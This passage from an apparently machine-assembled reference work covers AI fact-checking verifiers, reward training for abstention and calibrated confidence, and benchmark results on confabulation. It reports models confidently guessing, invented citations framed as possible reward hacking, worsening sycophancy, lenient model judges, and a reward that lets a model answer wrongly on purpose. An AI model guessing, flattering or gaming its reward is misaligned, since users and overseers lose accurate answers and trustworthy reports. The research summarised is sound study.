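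The same study shows why a single error rate can mislead. Llama 3.1 recognised only 39% of the claims that the evidence contradicted, but it labelled another 40% "not enough evidence", and a filter that accepts only supported claims would reject both groups. The filter would wrongly accept the remaining 21%, which Llama 3.1 labelled as supported. Mistral labelled 38% of the contradicted claims as supported, and Qwen3 labelled 1%. Qwen3's caution also led it to miss about a third of the claims that were supported.

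Asking the generator to quote its source lets a program easily confirm that the quotation appears in the document, but this doesn't show that the quotation supports the whole claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models on clinical claims and found that exact quotations fully supported between 34% and 79% of the claims they accompanied, depending on the model. In many other cases, the quotation supported part of the claim and the model had added the rest.

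### Checking claims against retrieved sources

A verifier that is given no source document has to find its own evidence, so its results depend on its search as well as its judgement. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two verifiers examined 2,000 claims made by Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of them unsupported and the other 11.0%. Discarding every claim that either verifier found unsupported would remove 31.1% of the claims, while discarding only those that both found unsupported would remove 8.7%. These figures are not enough to determine which policy is more accurate.

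Comparing a verifier's verdicts with human labels helps, but people also judge claims differently. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared models' verdicts on AI search answers with those of two annotators, who labelled separate sets of claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. Agreement with the other annotator was lower, at 80% to 90%. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, missing 7 unsupported claims in one set and 14 in the other. The best current models can do well, but an error rate measured on one person's labels may not hold for another's.

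Missing evidence is a bigger problem for rare facts. *LLMpedia* (2026) had a model write an encyclopaedia from its own knowledge and checked the claims against sources. It rated 68.4% of them true and 30.5% unverifiable, and the sources contradicted only about 1%. Some of the unverifiable claims must be confabulations and others may be obscure truths, but the check cannot separate them. Rejecting them all would discard any that are true, while accepting them all would leave nearly a third of the text unverified. Human experts agreed with the automated verdicts least often on contradicted claims, because it is easy to mistake missing evidence for a contradiction.

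If somebody publishes that encyclopaedia online, the next verifier could search the web for one of the unverifiable claims, find the encyclopaedia's article and mark the claim as supported. The claim would then enter another model's training set, although it is no more likely to be true than when the first model generated it. Roughly a quarter of web pages contain AI text, so a verifier may often find such sources. They are most dangerous for obscure subjects, where no human-written page contradicts them.

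Counting sources does not help if they have a common origin. Ten pages that copied a date from the same chatbot answer provide one piece of evidence. The system that Hobbs and Hinson tested has a rule to count evidence with a shared origin only once. But they switched web search off when they ran it on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, so its performance there is no evidence that the rule works. The benchmark could not reveal the problem anyway, because it supplies the document and tests only whether the claim follows from it.

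The safest remedy is to check claims against sources whose information demonstrably did not come from language models, such as civil registers, court records, measurements or original scientific papers. Web archives from before 2022 are also largely free of AI text, though they cannot confirm anything that has changed since. With either option, a verifier can confirm fewer claims, so it will again wrongly reject more rare truths.

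### Contested judgements

No source can settle some questions, such as whether a treatment's benefits justify its risks or who was to blame for a war. For these, a verifier can check only whether a judge agrees with the answer. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two people and two language models assessed 100 answers about biomedical claims, with difficult cases deliberately over-represented. Agreement was low, and one model rarely reached the same verdict as either person. An answer could also reach the right verdict from evidence that did not support it. The researchers left disagreements between the two people unresolved and did not let a model decide.

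Because a filter has to accept or reject each document, using one judge for all of them will make the training set present that judge's opinion as the settled view. Repeated rounds will strengthen that opinion, much as models in the theory of Yi and colleagues move towards their verifier's centre. Developers can avoid some of this by attributing a contested claim to its source before they check it. For example, a verifier can confirm from a book that one historian argued a war was mainly one country's fault and that another disagreed, although no verifier can establish whose fault it was.

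## Rewarding checked answers and teaching models to abstain

Developers can also put the verifier inside the training loop. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times, and an answer key or a set of program tests scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the successful ones and less likely to produce answers like the failures, whereas a filter only discards the failures. The updated model writes the next batch of attempts, so the synthetic data is produced during training.

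A common version of the method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This makes the method a poor way to teach arbitrary facts, because a model that has never read a person's birthday has only about a 2% chance of guessing it in eight attempts. Reward training mainly changes how a model uses what it has already learned, including whether it answers when it is unsure.

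### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability q of being right scores q on average. "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy even when q is 1 in 365. An abstention can never score above the average of its group, so training either leaves abstentions as common as they were or makes them rarer.

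Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the tests used to compare models also encourage guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions could place an abstention below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers choose data and training methods partly by such scores, so the tests can influence models even if nobody uses them directly as rewards.

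Accuracy can be misleading when models are able to abstain. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and declined the rest. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on accuracy only because it declined questions that it could sometimes have guessed correctly.

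### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, which some school examinations have long used. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

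This is positive only if q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score if the model answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

This rule gives different scores to the two imaginary models from the start of this reference, which tied on accuracy with 50 right answers each. Model A, with 50 wrong answers, scores 50 − 150 = −100, and Model B, with 10, scores 50 − 30 = 20.

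No single threshold suits every use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. A test can then check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises, and a model that guesses when told to can abstain on other questions without losing points.

They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who cared only about the share of right answers would reject it. With a stated penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. But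 stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than declining every question.

### Evidence that reward training increases guessing

The best-known warning came from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025. On PersonQA, a test of public facts about people, o3 had a confabulation rate of 33% and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1. Yet o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and said it needed more research to understand why. The smaller o4-mini was only 36% accurate, which OpenAI attributed partly to the model knowing less about the world.

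These figures cannot isolate the effect of reward training, because o1 was also trained this way and the models differed in other ways. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5, released later in 2025, still confabulates but does so significantly less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons, so the rise was not the start of a steady trend.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. In one case, the model was given a problem about the average of some consecutive numbers with a key condition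 removed, and it assumed that there were 18 numbers and calculated an answer.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which the model o3-mini made by deleting or blurring information in the originals. On these problems, the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training.

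| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Most accuracy scores on solvable problems fell by 5 percentage points or less, with larger drops on a set of only 40 problems. Using 50% unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more, with Llama's average falling from about 36% to 25%.

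The result on factual questions is striking because all the training problems were mathematical. But every question in the factual test was unanswerable (one asked where all aliens are located), so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues tested solvable questions only in mathematics, so their results don't show how many ordinary factual questions the models would now wrongly decline.

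Their reward taught the model to abstain when a question was defective, but not when it didn't know the answer to a sound question, such as when a stranger was born. On a solvable problem, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so guessing could only help, even when the problem was too hard for the model. The refusals in SYNTH have a similar limit to the extent that they respond to absurd or ambiguous questions.

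The training signal also contained some noise. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded a model for declining a problem it could have solved.

### Training with a threshold

The reward must score a wrong answer below an abstention to discourage guessing on answerable questions. TruthRL (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. TruthRL reports that this reduced confabulation by 28.9% compared with ordinary reward training. But the penalty is fixed, so a hospital that wanted a threshold of 90% would need a differently trained model.

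An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, varied the penalty during training and stated the threshold in each prompt, but the model behaved almost identically at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose two of four attempts are right and two are wrong:

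| Threshold | Rewards | Difference from average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 90% | 1, 1, −9, −9 | 5, 5, −5, −5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The penalty for a mistake is nine times as large at the higher threshold, but the division removes this difference before it can affect training, except in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Part of the difference remains in those groups, but they were rare.

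He and colleagues removed the division in their own method, RLEC, because it makes the penalty grow without limit as t approaches 100%, so high thresholds would have dominated training. They gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds until a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This does not change when answering is better than abstaining, because all the rewards at a given threshold are multiplied by the same positive number.

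They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical and half from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that come with documents. When they raised the stated threshold from 10% to 90%, RLEC's average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its precision rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of what a user asking for 90% would expect. TruthRL hardly responded to the threshold. On competition mathematics, raising the threshold removed RLEC's wrong answers much faster than its right ones, so the model was not abstaining at random.

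### Rewarding stated confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model can answer every question and state how confident it is. The usual way to score this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 80% confidence, a right answer has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one has a score of 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this from the ordinary reward in a method called RLCR:

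reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is smallest when c = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%.

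The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, identified which rewards encourage this. Giving the Brier score twice the weight of correctness does so. If a model has probability p of being right and states that confidence, its expected reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberate error at 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would score better by failing every such question. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to do this on some questions in real datasets, while the safe rewards were resistant to it.

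They also proved that the safe rewards are closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a model faces the same question in a separate quiz for every threshold t from 0% to 100%, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Stating 60% confidence amounts to answering in all the quizzes with thresholds below 60% and abstaining in the rest. The RLCR reward is exactly twice the average score across the quizzes. Rewarding stated confidence and rewarding the choice to answer or abstain therefore train the same judgement.

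Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked one or both of the documents needed to answer them. They tested it on those questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
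|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both results are what we would expect if the model stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because it got more questions right, and worsened on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. RLCR cut the calibration error on those datasets by about half, to 21 percentage points, which is still large.

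### Whether caution extends to ordinary facts

An average over several datasets can hide a failure on one of them. He and colleagues report results for each dataset separately for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model they trained with all three rewards. They set accuracy targets from 0% to 90% and measured how far the model's precision fell below each target, counting zero if it met the target. For RLCR, they treated an answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was below the target. The table shows the average shortfall in percentage points.

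| Test | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 10.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Questions with documents (HotpotQA) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Specialist knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 26.5 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 37.2 | 36.7 | 36.8 |

Both confidence methods eliminated the shortfall in competition mathematics but barely reduced it for obscure facts. RLEC still improved its overall score on SimpleQA Verified, which subtracts points for wrong answers, from −0.31 to −0.13. Its precision hardly changed, so it must have answered fewer questions and therefore given fewer wrong answers. RLCR's score did not improve.

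He and colleagues point out that errors on SimpleQA often come from missing knowledge. That explains why accuracy was below 10% when the model had to answer everything, but a cautious model without the knowledge would decline nearly every question. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can check a mathematical answer by working through the problem again, but can't check an invented date this way. The earlier results on self-checking fit this explanation, since more reasoning did not help models judge facts they had barely learned.

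The problem may be smaller in larger models trained on a wider range of questions. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without any stated penalty, though it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. A released model can therefore learn much more caution about obscure facts than these experiments produced.

### Rewards from documents

Short questions with an answer key are a small part of what people ask. For longer answers, a developer can retrieve documents and reward the model according to how well they support what it wrote. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if it passed such a check and 0 if it contained an error. They reported that confabulation in open-ended answers fell by 39.3%. They also reported that the model learned to say "I don't know" to short questions, which reduced its wrong answers by 44.4%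 on PopQA, a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects.

An all-or-nothing reward of this kind penalizes one false detail as heavily as ten, so it strongly favors leaving out details the model is uncertain about. The model could also learn to say very little unless the developer separately rewards useful content. As with filtering, the model learns the verifier's errors too.

*CalibraRL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with retrieved passages in its prompt, and penalizes a wrong answer more if the model had given it a high probability. The reward for abstaining depends on whether the model's other attempts at the same question were right. Abstaining wastes knowledge if most attempts succeed but prevents an error if most of them fail, and a fixed reward for "I don't know" would be the same in both cases.

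### Forecasts and questions without an answer key

A developer can ask a model about future events before anyone knows the answers. The model states a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June, and the developer scores it once the outcome is known. If the event happens after the model's training text ends, the outcome is new data that the model cannot have memorised.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 expected for an overconfident forecast of 90%. On any one such question, though, the 90% forecast will probably score better, because the event will probably happen. Training needs many resolved questions to favour the 70% forecast.

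In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and related news headlines. It matched or surpassed o1 in accuracy, and its probabilities were much better calibrated. According to He and colleagues, Turtel's team also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that a large forecasting error kept its full weight.

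Forecasting trains a model to weigh incomplete evidence, which many practical questions require more than a mathematics exam does. But it rewards good probabilities for events, and a model could learn to give those without becoming more careful about facts such as an obscure chemist's birthday. The results on SimpleQA Verified are a reason to test separately whether the model also becomes more careful about such facts.

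Nobody can directly measure whether a model's caution extends to questions that can never be checked. The closest substitute is to train the model on one kind of question and test it on another whose answers the researchers know, as Damani's and Shi's teams did. Those tests show that caution can spread beyond the training subject, but they all use questions that have a definite answer or definitely have none, unlike requests to judge a historical figure or advise on a career.

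For such requests, developers often use another model as the judge. Kalai and colleagues note that model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct even in mathematics, where answers can be checked. If a judge approves wrong answers more readily when they can't be checked, rewarding its approval would encourage the same confident guessing that a penalty for wrong answers is meant to prevent.

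## What released models show

Today's models do much better on factual tests than those of two years ago, which is not what we would expect if synthetic data were steadily eroding what models know. But this improvement doesn't show whether synthetic data helped, made no difference, or prevented a larger gain.

### What a comparison of releases can show

To isolate the effect of synthetic data, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in that respect. Successive releases differ in many ways. The newer model may be larger, reason for longer before it answers, or have had more training in when to decline. Developers also usually don't disclose how much of the training data is synthetic.

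Models differ in how often they decline to answer, and this alone can make a ranking meaningless. The research group Epoch AI runs a corrected, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, as described in its *SimpleQA Verified*. When it asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Counting correct answers would have made the two Claude models look ignorant, although they may have known much more than they stated. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure knowledge better, but they don't show whether a model would admit ignorance to an ordinary user.

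Extra reasoning and search can also raise scores without any change in the training data. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports this effect for reasoning in a single model. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test with web search, but only 35% fewer on a test of what the models remember. A comparison that allowed search would therefore have overstated how much more the newer model had learned.

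Test questions can also leak into the training data. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Synthetic data could make leaks harder to find, because a paraphrased question no longer matches the original word for word. Later models may also do better on SimpleQA partly because OpenAI selected its questions to be difficult for GPT-4, whose gaps in knowledge differ from theirs.

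### Accuracy and guessing

On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind reported 54.5% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy on such tests can differ considerably from precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on another Google test of remembered facts, GPT-5 got 55.7% of all questions right, but 64.3% of those it attempted.

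More recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The net score ranges from −100 to 100. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

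Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives current results for a revised version of the test. The table combines these with the company's earlier results for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The values for wrong answers and precision were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
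| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% |

The improvement in Fable 5.2 is probably larger than it looks, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, since Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the questions, and scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models. However, the figures describe a product rather than a single model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's system sent 9% of the questions for Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the Fable 5.2 result also allows for such a fallback.

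Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Fable 5.2's rate works out at about 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, with a hallucination rate of 59%, and gives 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

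Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a hallucination rate of only 4%. Carbon's net score at medium reasoning effort is at most 64, because three versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top places with 67, 65 and 64. Given its hallucination rate, Carbon therefore got at most about 65% of the questions right. It appears to know less than Fable 5.2, but it gives a wrong answer to fewer than 4 questions in 100, compared with about 12 for Fable 5.2.

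Which of the two is more reliable depends on the cost of an error. Suppose Carbon gets 60 of 100 questions right and 1.6 wrong. If a wrong answer costs one point, Fable 5.2 wins by 67 to about 58. If it costs nine points, the penalty that suits a user who wants 90% confidence, Carbon scores about 46 and Fable 5.2 scores −29. (Fable 5.2 might decline more often if it knew about the larger penalty.)

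A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the next lowest rate at 8%.

Accuracy has risen fairly steadily, but caution has gone up and down. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. At Anthropic, the rate rose from 64% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the test, but The Decoder reports that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. These reversals look more like the result of choices in reward training than of a gradual build-up of synthetic text.

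### Phi, gpt-oss and Nemotron

Developers have published more about the data for a few smaller models. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), synthetic data made up 40% of phi-4's training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. Much of the synthetic text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft compared phi-4 with several other models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on SimpleQA, whose score combines accuracy and precision.

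| Model | Parameters | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| phi-3 | 14 billion | 44.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 80.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 66.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | not disclosed | 74.6 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat its teacher in mathematics but recalled hardly any obscure facts. Its small size, rather than its synthetic data, may partly explain the poor recall, since all three models with 14 billion parameters scored below 8 on SimpleQA, a test of such facts. Microsoft also trained phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which lowers its score but makes it more reliable. Size doesn't explain all the differences between models, because Llama 3.3 scored twice as high as a Qwen model of about the same size.

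A smaller experiment in the same report comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. Microsoft trained models with 13 billion parameters without any ordinary web pages and compared them with phi-3, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The model trained only on synthetic data scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on a programming test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages replaced half of the synthetic data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points and the programming gain was 13.3. This fits the experiments on rewriting, in which a seed document supplied facts that a generator would otherwise have had to recall. The result is some of the best evidence from a commercial developer that some kinds of synthetic data weaken factual recall, although phi-3's training may have differed in other ways.

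OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, show a similar combination of strengths and weaknesses. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in August 2025 that they were in effect the next Phi models. He cited their strong benchmark results, their patchy general knowledge, and Sébastien Bubeck's move to OpenAI from Microsoft, where he had led the Phi work. OpenAI's model card describes the training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, but does not specify how much of it was synthetic. It would be circular to infer from the models' weak recall that they were trained on synthetic data, and then to blame that data for the weak recall.

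The two gpt-oss models are a more useful test of size because OpenAI released them together and describes their training in the same terms. At high reasoning effort and without tools, the model with about 117 billion parameters scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, and the one with 21 billion scored 91.7%. The gap in factual recall was much wider. On SimpleQA, the larger model answered 16.8% of questions correctly and the smaller one 6.7%. Both rarely declined to answer, and they got 78% and 91% of the questions wrong, respectively. OpenAI's explanation is much the same as for o4-mini, that smaller models know less about the world.

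Models from other developers show the same pattern as OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis finds that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with total parameter count across models with downloadable weights. A method of reasoning applies to many problems and takes up relatively little space, whereas each arbitrary fact has to be stored separately. Any small model with good training in mathematics and programming should therefore reason well but recall facts poorly, whoever wrote its training text. Training data can still outweigh size. WikiExpert, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten Wikipedia, answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than the larger gpt-oss model.

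*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, partly from this corpus, scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size and was trained on a similar amount of text. Better selection of web pages may account for some of the gain, and MMLU mostly covers textbook subjects. The result is evidence against broad damage from a large synthetic share, but it doesn't show whether the model became less reliable on obscure facts. The same is true of NVIDIA's later gains on GPQA and MMLU-Pro from synthetic questions.

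### Weaknesses that have faded

Invented references were among the first confabulations to become widely known. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites earlier estimates that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, and reports that newer models still do this, but less often.

A Stanford study from November 2026 gives more reason for optimism. Owen Queen and a colleague selected 50 widely cited behaviours of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in newer models, after an average of about 16 months, and that the newest models hardly ever invented references. Overlong reasoning about simple arithmetic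 disappeared within six weeks of first being described. But three weaknesses had worsened, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

The two accounts of invented references can both be true if the newest models no longer invent references on the original prompts but still do so for some other kinds of request. Developers are also most likely to fix well-known weaknesses, and they can train on the prompts that made a weakness famous. A gradual loss of obscure facts would be much harder to notice and would probably not appear on a list of widely cited behaviours.

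*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* questions whether missing knowledge is the main cause of invented references. An invented reference looks as convincing as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it, so training on human or model preferences may reward it. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, the rate of invention should depend only on how hard a reference is to produce. The paper proposes comparing versions of the same base model after each stage of training, using some questions for which no correct reference exists. The same approach would help in studying synthetic data, because it avoids comparing models that differ in many other ways.

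### One right answer and sixteen

Most factual tests count a single answer to each question, which can hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on 544 simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting instruction, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

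| Model | Single answers right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 answers to a prompt right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model always failed and half from prompts it failed only sometimes. Refusals also count as failures, and they lowered Fable 5.2's score by about 2.5 points.

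The difference between the two kinds of failure also matters for facts. A user who asks the same question several times may notice that a model is guessing, because the answers vary. Repetition would not expose an error that the model has learned firmly, for example from many synthetic documents containing the same mistake. A factual test with one attempt per question counts both kinds of failure the same way.

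*Humanity's First Exam* has hardly any questions that require factual recall, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. A closer parallel to confabulation is the 8% in which a model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. The failure rates are also higher than one would expect in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one earlier model to fail. Individual human answers to the 136 original prompts were right 90.8% of the time.

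### No general collapse so far

These results rule out a general collapse of factual knowledge in leading models up to late 2026. Accuracy on difficult questions, including private ones, has risen while developers used more synthetic text and AI writing spread across the web. GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on text from GPT-5.6, yet it guessed much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and had slightly more factual knowledge. Evidently, a model trained on an earlier model's text does not have to guess as often as the earlier model did. However, this text may have been only a small part of the data, and later training may have corrected its effects.

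Higher scores on AA-Omniscience don't rule out a smaller loss among singleton facts. Test writers need questions whose answers they can confirm, so they favour facts that appear in reliable and often well-known sources. A fact that appears only on the website of a village history society is unlikely to become a test question, but repeated copying would remove such facts first.

The scores also don't show what caused the gains. Larger models, better reasoning, cleaner human text and training in abstention could have produced them with or without synthetic data. To find out, a developer could train two large models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, replace part of the human text with synthetic text in only one of them, and test both on rare facts before any training in abstention. Microsoft's comparison with phi-3 comes fairly close to this at 13 billion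 parameters, where the effect depended on whether the synthetic text was based on human documents.

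## Forecasting how accurate and honest future models will be

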